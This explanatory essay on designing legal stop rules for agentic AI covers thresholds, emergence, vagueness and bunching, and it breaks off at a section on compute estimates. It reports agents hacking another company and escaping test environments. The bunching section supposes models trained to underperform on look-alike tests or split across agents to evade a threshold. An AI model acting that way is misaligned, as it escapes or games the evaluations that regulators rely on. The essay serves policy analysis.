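# When a national government might halt increasingly agentic AI, and the thresholds that could trigger it

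## What a stop rule for AI agents consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, usually with software tools, and reacting to the results. As of late 2026, agents work for hours at a time on software and research tasks with no person directing the steps. Some of this work has gone badly wrong. In the summer, agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several AI bills from members of both parties in the US Congress. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals, none of them law, that would let the federal government block a dangerous model.

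A stop rule is a legal rule that requires the training, internal use or release of an AI system to halt once a stated condition is met. A government with the power to order a halt can set such a rule in advance or decide case by case. The condition is hard to state for agents because systems are agentic by degrees. They vary in how much autonomy they have, how much they plan, how closely they pursue a goal and how much they directly affect the world. A chatbot that looks up one web page before it answers is already somewhat agentic.

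### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. Developers train a model by feeding a very large body of text through a network of numerical parameters, called weights, and adjusting the weights until the network predicts the text well. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

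After this first stage, called pretraining, developers usually add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task can be to give a single answer or to carry out a long series of steps, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. Practice on these longer tasks prepares a model to work as an agent.

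A trained model by itself only turns text into more text. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the key difference is that a model answers a query in one pass, while an agent gathers what it needs, acts, observes the result and adjusts. Ordinary software lets a model work this way, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides that software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness carries out the model's commands, such as opening a file, and returns each result as new text. The model reads the result and writes the next command, and this loop continues until the task is finished or the software ends the run. The scaffold supplies memory and tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) separates short-term memory, which holds the context of the current task, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions.

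The model and the agent are different objects, which makes a law harder to draft. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent by two terms, θ for the model's weights and Σ for the scaffold (prompts, memory, tools and control logic), and the agent's behaviour depends on both. Changing Σ while θ stays fixed produces a different agent. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) works with five scaffold components, each either on or off: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. That gives 2⁵ = 32 possible agents from one model, and a sixth component would give 64. Because a developer can add a tool without further training, a law that covers only θ will not cover the change, and a law that covers the agent has to specify which of the 32 to test.

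### The five components

Every stop rule must specify what quantity it measures, what value triggers a halt, who does the measuring, what must halt, and what permits a restart. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 and since revised, is the example here because its July text specifies all five.

Legislatures want to prevent severe harm, but nobody can measure harm that has not happened. Drafters therefore tend to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the law is meant to prevent. Examples are training compute and the score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The alternative is to ask an official for a judgement, as the July bill does. Its trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tie to a single incident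 with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. To apply these figures, an official has to forecast harm rather than measure it.

A lower threshold stops more dangerous systems but also more harmless ones. Where the trigger is a judgement, a lower standard of proof has the same effect.

If each developer does its own measuring, the same value can mean different things at different companies. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of Meta, whose framework makes safeguards mandatory only when a model has every capability a threat scenario requires, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may act on partial signs. Two functionally similar models could then fall on opposite sides of the line. The example is hypothetical, but it requires only that two companies use different definitions. Under the July bill, a licensed private verifier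 that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and the Secretary of Commerce then decides whether to issue an order.

A stop rule can cover one model or a whole class of models, and it can forbid all use or allow safety research. It also assumes that the developer is able to halt the models it covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill, would require the largest developers to keep that ability, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A country could easily enact such a requirement without a rule about when models must be halted, or the reverse.

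The restart condition probably gets the least attention of the five, though it matters a good deal. Under the July bill, a halt ends if the government does nothing, because a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only on a fresh finding, and has to justify the order at a hearing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has adopted the reverse arrangement for itself, so its halt continues if nothing improves. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and will wait longer if it judges its safety and security work insufficient by then. The two arrangements lead to different outcomes when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be with a new model.

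A government can also hold a model back with hardly any of this in place. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. As quoted by the Center for American Progress, neither OpenAI's announcement nor its chief executive's post mentions a measured quantity or a threshold. Another developer could not have told from those statements whether its own next model would face the same request.

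### Scope thresholds and stop thresholds

In public debate, people often confuse scope thresholds with stop thresholds. A scope threshold is a value that determines which developers or models a law covers, while a stop threshold is a value or finding at which a covered activity must halt.

The best-known figure in American bills, 10²⁶ operations of training compute, is a scope threshold, not a stop threshold. The July FRONTIER Act uses it to define a frontier model, a term that elsewhere loosely means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on reporting duties, with further duties at higher levels of revenue and spending, but crossing it does not halt development or make the model illegal. A separate bill, for a testing programme at the Department of Energy, uses the same figure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would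 push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the figure as deliberately high, so that it covers frontier-class models and leaves out routine commercial ones.

A stop threshold needs a better proxy than a scope threshold does. If a scope threshold catches a harmless model, the developer files some unnecessary reports, whereas a stop threshold would halt a project costing perhaps billions of dollars. A crude number that a developer can calculate before training begins is therefore adequate for a scope threshold but much harder to defend for a stop threshold.

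The emergency power in the July bill covers only frontier models as the bill defines them, so it would not apply to a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations, however dangerous that model proved to be.

### What does not count as a stop

Most existing law on frontier models contains no stop rule. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to a summary of a survey by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. A developer can comply fully with either law and still continue with a model whose reports alarm everyone who reads them. Liability makes a developer pay after harm has occurred, and prevents harm only to the extent that the prospect of paying changes the developer's behavior beforehand.

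Disclosure, audits and tests can all feed a stop rule, as the verifier's referral does in the July bill, but a further provision has to turn the finding into a halt. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models, to test them before release. CAISI could not block a release under that framework, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead anyway. The Institute argues that such a requirement constrains developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, but even a fully staffed CAISI would only produce information for others to act on.

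A permanent ban, unlike a temporary hold, has no restart condition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September for a bill that would permanently forbid companies to develop or deploy "superintelligence", which their summary defines partly as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a general stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and argues for a slower pace with temporary holds. The disagreement is partly about whether anyone could ever show such a system to be safe. If no evidence could show this, a restart condition would be a loophole, but if some evidence could, a permanent ban would give up the benefits even of systems shown to be safe.

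### Training, internal deployment and release

A stop rule can apply to training, when the model's weights are still changing; to internal deployment, when the developer uses the model inside the company, before or without releasing it; or to release, when outsiders get access.

Agents weaken the case for starting a stop rule at release, which is when regulators deal with most products. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Jacobs, a sponsor of one of the three proposals, complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". An escape from a test environment happens inside the developer's own operations, where a rule that begins at release does not apply. The July FRONTIER Act accordingly covers development and internal use as well as deployment,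 which it defines as making a model available to third parties.

A rule can also halt only some of the activity at one of these points. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day period after training during which it will not use a new frontier model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News reports that security and safety work may continue once the company has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

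### One invented rule at two points

Suppose a statute covers every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and contains the following rule.

- **Quantity:** how many of 50 simulated break-ins into company networks an agent built on the model completes without human help.
- **Value:** more than 20%, which means 11 or more.
- **Who measures:** CAISI, with the strongest scaffold it can assemble.
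- **What halts:** release of the model.
- **Restart:** a new test, on the version the developer intends to release, with a result of 20% or less.

A developer finishes training a model in April, gives it to its staff in May and plans to release it in September. CAISI tests it in August. The agent completes 14 of 50 break-ins (28%), and the release is halted. The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter. In October the agent completes 6 of 50 (12%), and the release goes ahead.

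The rule kept the unfiltered version from the public, as its drafters intended. But the developer's staff had used that version for about three months before anyone outside the company tested it, and during that time a thief could have copied the original weights from the company's servers.

A 50-task test can also put an agent on the wrong side of the 20% line by chance. If the tasks are independent, an agent whose true success rate is 18% will complete 11 or more of them in about 28% of tests, and the rule will halt it. An agent with a true rate of 25% will complete 10 or fewer in about 26% of tests, and pass. More tasks would make both errors less likely, but the test would take more time and computing.

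If the rule halted training instead of release, CAISI would have to test the model during training, using checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. If the agent completed 3 break-ins in February, 7 in early March and 12 (24%) in late March, the last result would trigger the rule and halt training with a month left. The staff would never receive a finished model, and there would be no finished weights to steal, but someone would still have to guard the checkpoint that scored 24%.

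The restart condition no longer works for an unfinished model. At release, the developer could lower the score by adding refusals and a filter, because CAISI was testing a product. An unfinished model has no release version. If CAISI tests the bare checkpoint instead, the score will not fall unless the weights change, and the rule forbids the training that would change them. Read literally, the rule turns a temporary hold into a permanent ban on that model. The drafters would need a condition that the developer can meet while training is suspended, such as better protection of the weights or a more secure place to run tests, so the restart would depend on a different measure from the halt.

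The evidence is also weaker during training. A checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning stage may score low because the model has had little practice at long tasks, and most of the improvement could come in the last few weeks. Earlier tests would then give the regulator very little warning.

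## Whether a line can be drawn if agents differ from language models only by scale

Under the invented break-in rule, a developer may release an agent that completes 10 of 50 simulated break-ins but not one that completes 11. Nobody believes that the eleventh break-in turns a safe agent into a dangerous one. A sceptic can extend this point into a general argument against stop rules for agents, which has four premises.

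1. A language model and a system that plans a few steps ahead are the same kind of system.
2. Scale leads from these systems to agents that plan far ahead, and there is no jump on the way.
3. Without a jump, any line is arbitrary.
4. A government cannot justify or enforce an arbitrary line.

If all four claims were true, a legislature could not halt the dangerous agents without halting every language model. The claims about scale are partly right, but those about arbitrary lines are mostly wrong. Drawing a line on a continuous scale does still have real drawbacks.

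### Predicting text and pursuing reward

Pretraining and reinforcement learning optimise different quantities. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the tokens (text fragments) of a document, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The model's prediction of x₂ does not affect x₃, because somebody wrote the document before training began.

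In reinforcement learning, what the system does now affects the situations it meets later. The usual objective is to maximise the expected discounted reward:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

The r terms are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum, called the effective horizon, roughly measures how many steps ahead the system takes into account. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.003% of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.999.

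The formula partly supports the sceptic. A developer can raise γ gradually from 0, where only the immediate reward counts, without changing the system's mathematical form. Behaviour can still change abruptly. Suppose a system can take a reward of 1 now or work for 20 steps towards a reward of 5. At γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth about 0.6, so the system takes the immediate reward. At γ = 0.999 the later reward is worth 4.9, so the system works for it. The preference switches at about γ = 0.92, an effective horizon of 13 steps. Other rewards would move the switch, so no single value of γ marks where planning begins. Developers also often train language models on finite tasks without discounting, where the task's length limits how far ahead a reward can lie.

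A model that has only been pretrained fits less well into this family, because its training never scored the consequences of its output. But the training objective is a poor guide to what the finished system can do. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, note that researchers have used foundation models, large models trained on broad data, to perform planning tasks. They also cite evidence that some training procedures can lead a simple predictive algorithm to shift its users' interests when it was only supposed to predict them. A statute that defined agents by their training objective would miss systems like these and would cover a harmless program that had learned backgammon from rewards.

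### What changes besides scale

Much of the difference between a chatbot and an agent has little to do with scale. Different scaffolds can turn the same model into different agents, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) argues that the environment an agent works in matters as well. Tools, memory, permissions, inference compute and training on outcomes can all change while the number of weights stays the same.

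Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote in 2025 that a lack of lasting memory severely limited many language models' ability to pursue long-term goals. With more inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task, a model can consider more options and check more of its own work. Its permissions determine what it may do without asking for approval.

Permissions are clearly not a form of scale, even if a sceptic could fairly count inference compute as one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that a developer can consider separately from capability. One company can let its agent pay invoices, while another using the same model requires a person to approve every payment. The difference between those two agents is large, unrelated to scale, and easy to describe in a statute.

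The first premise is therefore false for agents, though it is more plausible for the models inside them. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can easily add tools and permissions, so a legislature might reasonably treat a model as dangerous if it would be dangerous with ordinary tools attached. The sceptic's argument would then depend on how scale changes the model itself.

### How reliable steps add up to long tasks

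If a task is a chain of n independent steps and a single failure ends the attempt, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability pⁿ. It succeeds half the time when n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success rate per step | Length completed half the time | Length completed 80% of the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | 0.003% |
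| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 99% |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long. This is the best support for the second premise, since it shows how an agent that handles short errands could become one that handles long projects without gaining a new kind of ability. However, this gain of 0.9 percentage points requires removing nine out of every ten errors, which may be hard.

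An agent can also reach 99.9% without a better model. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps end the attempt. A checking procedure in the scaffold might therefore be enough to move the agent into the 99.9% row. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported some evidence that recovery has improved. Its researchers read transcripts of failed runs and judged that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes than earlier ones, which tended to repeat the failed action.

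Researchers disagree about how well the chain describes real agents. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failure in each successive minute of the task. The 50% time horizon would then be a half-life, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of it, as in the table. METR measured 80% horizons that were between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons, so agents failed more often than a constant hazard rate predicts on tasks that were fairly short relative to their half-life.

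Ord changed his view in 2026 and concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that METR's curve cannot establish this, because it pools tasks of different difficulty. Even if each task had a constant hazard, agents would fail the harder ones early, and the pooled hazard would appear to decline. Separating the two explanations requires repeated runs of the same task. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs, and the results for five frontier models in the earlier of two data releases suggested instead that the hazard rises during a task. The analysis relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and a rising hazard is hard to distinguish from the effect of using human working time as a loose measure of difficulty. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

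The dispute affects how much longer tasks can become as agents make fewer errors per step. If the hazard (the chance of failing at the next step) grows in proportion to the progress already made, a tenfold cut in errors lengthens tasks only about threefold (√10). If the hazard declines as the task proceeds, the same cut lengthens them more than tenfold. The second premise holds either way, because none of these curves has a jump.

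### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Some researchers thought scale itself produced jumps in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might come from the choice of measure. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, an all-or-nothing measure, such as an exact match with the right answer, shows sharp jumps, while the probability the model assigns to each token improves smoothly with scale.

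The table above shows the same effect. As the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from practically zero to 37% to 90%. A researcher who counted only completed tasks would see an ability appear suddenly, even though the share of correct steps had improved steadily.

The all-or-nothing measure is often the right one for a stop rule, because an agent that fails after 60 of the 69 steps of a break-in has usually done little damage, while one that finishes may have done a great deal. Smooth underlying improvement gives a regulator a chance to see the danger coming, but the danger can still rise steeply over a short stretch of the scale. The second premise is therefore true of some measures and false of others, and the sceptic needs it to be true of the harm the law is meant to prevent.

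Later work has also found jumps that do not depend on the measure. Current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. This is a counterexample to the claim that all emergence is a mirage, but it may matter less for agents, since a model that writes down intermediate results can pass them through the same layers again. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that smoother measures remove some jumps and leave others. In some experiments, training runs that differed only in their random starting point fell into two groups, which suggests that an individual model can acquire an ability suddenly even when the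 average over many models rises gradually.

None of this work found a jump at the point where a language model becomes an agent, so a legislature should probably not wait for one before drawing a line.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Researchers who have tried to define agents for the purposes of policy mostly agree with the sceptic that there is no natural boundary. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) found no widely accepted definition and settled for systems that are agentic "to some significant degree". Chan and colleagues avoid a yes-or-no definition and name four characteristics that make a system more agentic:

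- underspecification, or how far it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, or how far it affects the world without a person in between;
- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as if it had been designed to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another and look ahead.

They compare a search engine with a system that compiles a literature review. A person using the search engine types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the text, while the other system needs only the topic. A system becomes a little more agentic with each piece of work it takes over from the person.

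In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues judge how agentic a system is by a different set of factors: the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability and independent execution. They thought GPT-4, then a leading model, was very different from the helpful agents of science fiction, but they saw "no clear line" between the two. They still proposed practices that become more relevant as agenticness increases, such as requiring a person's approval for certain actions and keeping the ability to interrupt the agent.

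Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come closest to a usable scale. They grade systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters), goal complexity and generality. These are their grades for four well-known systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
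| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and lower on every other dimension of agency, so ranking them overall requires deciding how much autonomy counts relative to goal complexity. The popular picture of a single continuum from chatbot to agent is therefore misleading, as is the idea that a law must find one point on it. Definitions of agency also differ in what they include. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as a core part of agency, whereas Chan and colleagues hold that a factory robot can be highly autonomous and have no agency, because its actions affect only the product it is making.

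Having several dimensions mostly helps a drafter, because some are easier to divide than others. It is easier to draw a line on whether a person must approve each payment, which is nearly a yes-or-no question, than on how complex a goal is. OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* suggests that governance could distinguish systems by level of autonomy, adaptiveness, domain of operation and scale of impact, which would let a legislature set a separate condition on each. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades are not ready for a statute. They assigned the grades by judgement, and they acknowledge that consistent measurement needs further work. If a halt applied at goal complexity 4, a developer would argue that its agent was a 3, and nobody could prove otherwise.

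### The paradox of the heap

The third premise is a version of the sorites paradox. According to Schiffer (2015), in *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness*, the paradox has troubled philosophers since the 4th century BC and takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But if that is true at every step, then a single grain is still a heap after all the others have been removed one at a time.

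The same reasoning applies to agents. An agent that can complete only one step unaided is not dangerous, and adding one more step never seems to make the difference, so no agent is dangerous, however many steps it can complete. But the reasoning also works in reverse, starting from an agent that can run a month-long hacking campaign alone. That agent is dangerous, and removing one step never seems to make the difference, so even a spell-checker is dangerous. Because the reasoning leads to contradictory conclusions, it supports neither.

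Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning in the sorites paradox goes wrong. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists three popular answers. The epistemic theory holds that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is. The degree theory holds that a statement such as "this is a heap" can be partly true. Supervaluationism holds that such a statement is true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making the word "heap" precise. A legislature does not need to choose between them, because all three allow for clear cases at both ends of the scale, and those cases are enough to rule out most possible places to draw a line.

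Vagueness is different from ignorance. Charles Sanders Peirce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in 1902 that a statement is vague when the uncertainty comes from the speaker's habits of language and not from missing information. With a new AI model, both are usually present. A test can settle whether an agent can break into a hospital network, but if everyone knows exactly what the agent can do and still disagrees about whether it is "highly autonomous", no test will help and somebody has to define the term.

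Blood-alcohol limits for drivers are an example of a stipulated line. Driving ability declines gradually as a person drinks, but most US states set the legal limit at 0.08% alcohol in the blood, and Utah sets it at 0.05%. The choice between 0.08% and 0.081% is arbitrary, and people can reasonably disagree about where to set the limit between 0.05% and 0.08%. A limit of 0.8% would be absurd, because many people would die before reaching it. A line can therefore be well supported in its general position even if its last digit is arbitrary, and the third premise does not distinguish between the two.

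A fixed line can also protect a regulator from the paradox. If an official compares each new model with the last one the government allowed, each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more capable than its predecessor. After twenty such comparisons, the government may have cleared a model that it would have halted at once if it had seen it first. A fixed line, such as 11 break-ins out of 50, stays the same no matter which models the government has already allowed.

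### Weighing false stops against missed dangers

A legislature can do better than point to clear cases, because the position of a line follows from what the two kinds of mistake cost. Call the probability that a system is dangerous q, the cost of wrongly halting a harmless system F, and the cost of wrongly allowing a dangerous one M. Leave aside any cost of halting a system that really is dangerous. A halt is then worthwhile when

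q × M > (1 − q) × F, which is the same as q > F / (F + M).

If halting a safe system cost $2 billion and failing to halt a dangerous one cost $50 billion (both invented figures), the government should halt any system with more than about a 3.8% chance of being dangerous. This threshold comes from the costs, so it does not require a jump in the risk.

A small error in placing the line also does little harm when risk rises smoothly. If the rule mistakenly lets through a system with a 4% chance of being dangerous, the expected loss is $2 billion, against $1.92 billion for halting it, so the mistake costs $80 million. Letting through a system with a 40% chance would cost nearly $19 billion more than halting it. The decision matters least for systems close to the line, which are also the ones that make the line look arbitrary. If risk did jump at some unknown point, a slight misplacement could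 cost far more. The lack of a jump therefore makes a line easier to justify, contrary to the sceptic's claim.

The difficult disagreement is about the costs. If a missed danger would cost $500 billion instead of $50 billion, the government should halt systems at about 0.4%, roughly a tenth of the earlier figure. People who expect agents to cause ordinary accidents will want a very different threshold from people who expect a catastrophe, and a better definition of an agent will not resolve their disagreement.

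A statute also cannot refer to q directly, since nobody can observe it, so it has to use a proxy. The resulting rule is over-inclusive when it catches systems that its purpose does not require it to catch, and under-inclusive when it misses systems that it should catch. If the proxy tracks danger closely, a well-placed line keeps both errors small. If the proxy is weak, moving the line reduces one error only by increasing the other. Training compute, for example, measures the arithmetic that produced the weights but does not measure the tools somebody later connects to them. A quantity can be a poor proxy at every value, and this is often the real weakness of a threshold whose value critics call arbitrary.

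### Rules and standards

A government that distrusts numerical thresholds can define the line in words. Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, from a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules are usually more expensive to create, because the legislature has to work out their content in advance. Standards are usually more expensive to apply, because people have to guess what they require and a court has to decide afterwards.

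The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose that a rule costs $20 million to write and $100,000 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $2 million to write and $1 million each time. The rule becomes cheaper after 20 cases. Police apply traffic law more often than that every day. If developers release five relevant models a year, a stop rule would take four years to reach 20 cases, and by then the agents might have changed so much that the legislature would have to write a new rule. On cost alone, frontier AI is a fairly weak candidate for detailed rules.

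Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out in advance how a rule applies to their plans than under a standard that receives its content only after they have acted. This favours rules for AI, since a developer about to spend billions of dollars on training wants to know whether it will be allowed to use the result. But the advantage depends on what the rule measures. A developer can calculate training compute before it starts, but it can't learn its score on a break-in test until there is a model to test. A threshold on test scores therefore leaves the developer uncertain for much of the project, even though it looks like a rule.

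Under a pure standard, a court may also decide what counted as an "unreasonably dangerous" agent only after the agent has caused a disaster, which is too late for the victims. A stop rule based on a standard therefore needs an official to apply it beforehand, as the Secretary of Commerce would apply the July FRONTIER Act's test of "imminent catastrophic risk".

*Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, defends standards against the complaint that words such as "reasonable" leave people without guidance. Its example is an Ohio "reasonable speed" statute that came before the courts in State v. Schaeffer in 1917. A duty to drive reasonably tells a driver to look at the road, the weather and the traffic, and to adjust. A developer could respond in the same way to a duty not to release an agent that it cannot reliably interrupt. This depends on the developer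 wanting to comply, because one that does not can claim that any safeguard was reasonable.

Standards do not avoid arbitrariness either. Timothy Endicott argues in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that vagueness is a feature of law itself and not just of its wording, so judges cannot always treat like cases alike. Two officials could apply the same words to two nearly identical agents and halt only one. A numerical threshold is chosen arbitrarily once, in public, and is the same for everyone, whereas a standard may require a new arbitrary choice in each borderline case. A sceptic who thinks arbitrariness is enough to condemn a law would also have to reject standards, and most of the legal system.

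Legal systems deal with unclear boundaries by giving somebody the authority to settle disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses Garner v Burr, an English case from around 1951 about a man who took a wheeled chicken coop onto the road without pneumatic tyres. The law required such tyres on "vehicles", and the magistrates and the Lord Chief Justice disagreed about whether the coop was one. The appeal court sent the case back with instructions to convict. On the encyclopedia's account, the court had to decide what Parliament had done by requiring tyres, not find the boundary of an English word. The requirement was meant to protect road surfaces, which a coop's bare wheels can damage just as a cart's can. A court deciding whether a chatbot with a search tool was an "agent" could likewise ask what harm the statute was meant to prevent.

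Drafters should also avoid unnecessary vagueness. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, defends vague law against the philosopher Roy Sorensen, who holds that people credit vagueness with benefits that come from generality. The distinction is useful whoever is right. "Any AI system that can execute commands on a computer" is general because it covers many products, but it is not very vague, while "a highly agentic system" is vague and may cover fewer. A legislature worried about missing new kinds of agent can often get the coverage it wants by using more general wording.

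Traffic law combines a fixed number with a broader standard. In many places, it is illegal to drive above a set alcohol limit, and also to drive while visibly impaired below it. The limit makes ordinary cases easy to decide, and the impairment standard covers dangerous drivers who are under the limit. Similarly, a stop rule could require a halt when an agent reaches a stated test result, and allow a halt below that result if there is other strong evidence. This would miss fewer dangerous agents than a number alone, but developers would lose some of the certainty that makes a fixed number attractive.

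The comparison with drunk-driving limits is imperfect because police can measure a driver's alcohol level within minutes, and decades of crashes have shown how it relates to risk. No comparable record exists for advanced agents, and a legislature could not responsibly wait for one if the harms might be very large. These differences do not show that a government cannot enforce a line, but they are good reasons to expect the first lines to be badly placed and to plan for revising them.

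### Focal points

Some lines are easier to keep than others even when they are no better placed. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term focal point for a solution that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. He observed that in war a ban on all poison gas is simpler to maintain than a limit on the amount, because a limit would require the two sides to agree on how much, where and against whom.

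Part of the appeal of 10²⁶ operations may be that it is a round number. Several governments could agree on it more easily than on 0.83 × 10²⁶, even if there were good evidence for the lower figure. A limit of zero is even easier to hold. Once a regulator has accepted 20% of simulated break-ins, a developer at 21% will ask for a small exception, and the next one will ask for 22%. A rule that halts any agent that copies its own weights to an outside computer without authorisation leaves less room for bargaining. This favours lines based on particular acts, which either happen or do not, over lines based on amounts. However, an act can be easy to recognise and still have little to do with the harm, and a prominent line in the wrong place is harder to move because everyone is used to it.

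### Why developers gather just below a threshold

When going slightly over a threshold triggers a large cost, many people stop just short of it. Economists who study taxes call this bunching.

Suppose that, under the break-in rule with its 20% line, each extra percentage point of break-in ability reflects general software skill worth $100 million to a developer, and a halt costs $600 million in delay. Without the rule, one developer would build an agent that scored 24%. Going from 20% to 24% would earn it $400 million, which is less than the cost of the halt, so it stays at 20%. Every other developer that would have chosen a level between 20% and 26% does the same, so their agents cluster at the line. A developer that would have chosen 30% accepts the halt because it gains $1 billion by going past the line.

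Random variation in test results lowers the rate at which developers' agents cluster. An agent somewhat below the line can still trigger the halt on a 50-task test. To keep the chance of this to around 5%, a developer needs an agent with a true rate no higher than about 13%. A noisier test therefore makes the rule stricter than its wording for cautious developers. Developers willing to take more risk can still submit an agent with a true rate of 22% and hope that it passes by chance.

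How developers get below the line determines whether bunching is a failure. If they remove the ability to break into networks, the rule has worked. But they might instead train the model to do badly on tasks that resemble the test, or divide the work between two agents that each score 15% and succeed far more often together. They could also stop just short of a compute threshold and improve the model in ways that the count leaves out. In these cases the agents remain dangerous, so a regulator has good reason to look more closely at a large group of agents just below a threshold.

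A government can weaken the incentive to stay just below the 20% line in a few ways. It can keep the test tasks secret and change them often, so that training to the test is harder. It can test combinations of agents that people are likely to use together. It can keep the power to act below the line, so that 19% offers less protection. It can also add duties in stages, such as closer monitoring at 10% and restricted access at 15%, so that less changes at any single point. These graduated duties would probably reduce the clustering just below 20% but not end it, because a halt is a large step however a government prepares for it.

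## Thresholds on training compute, cost and revenue

Most laws and bills that single out frontier models identify them by training compute, which a developer can calculate before buying any computing time.

### How to estimate training compute

For a transformer, the usual estimate is

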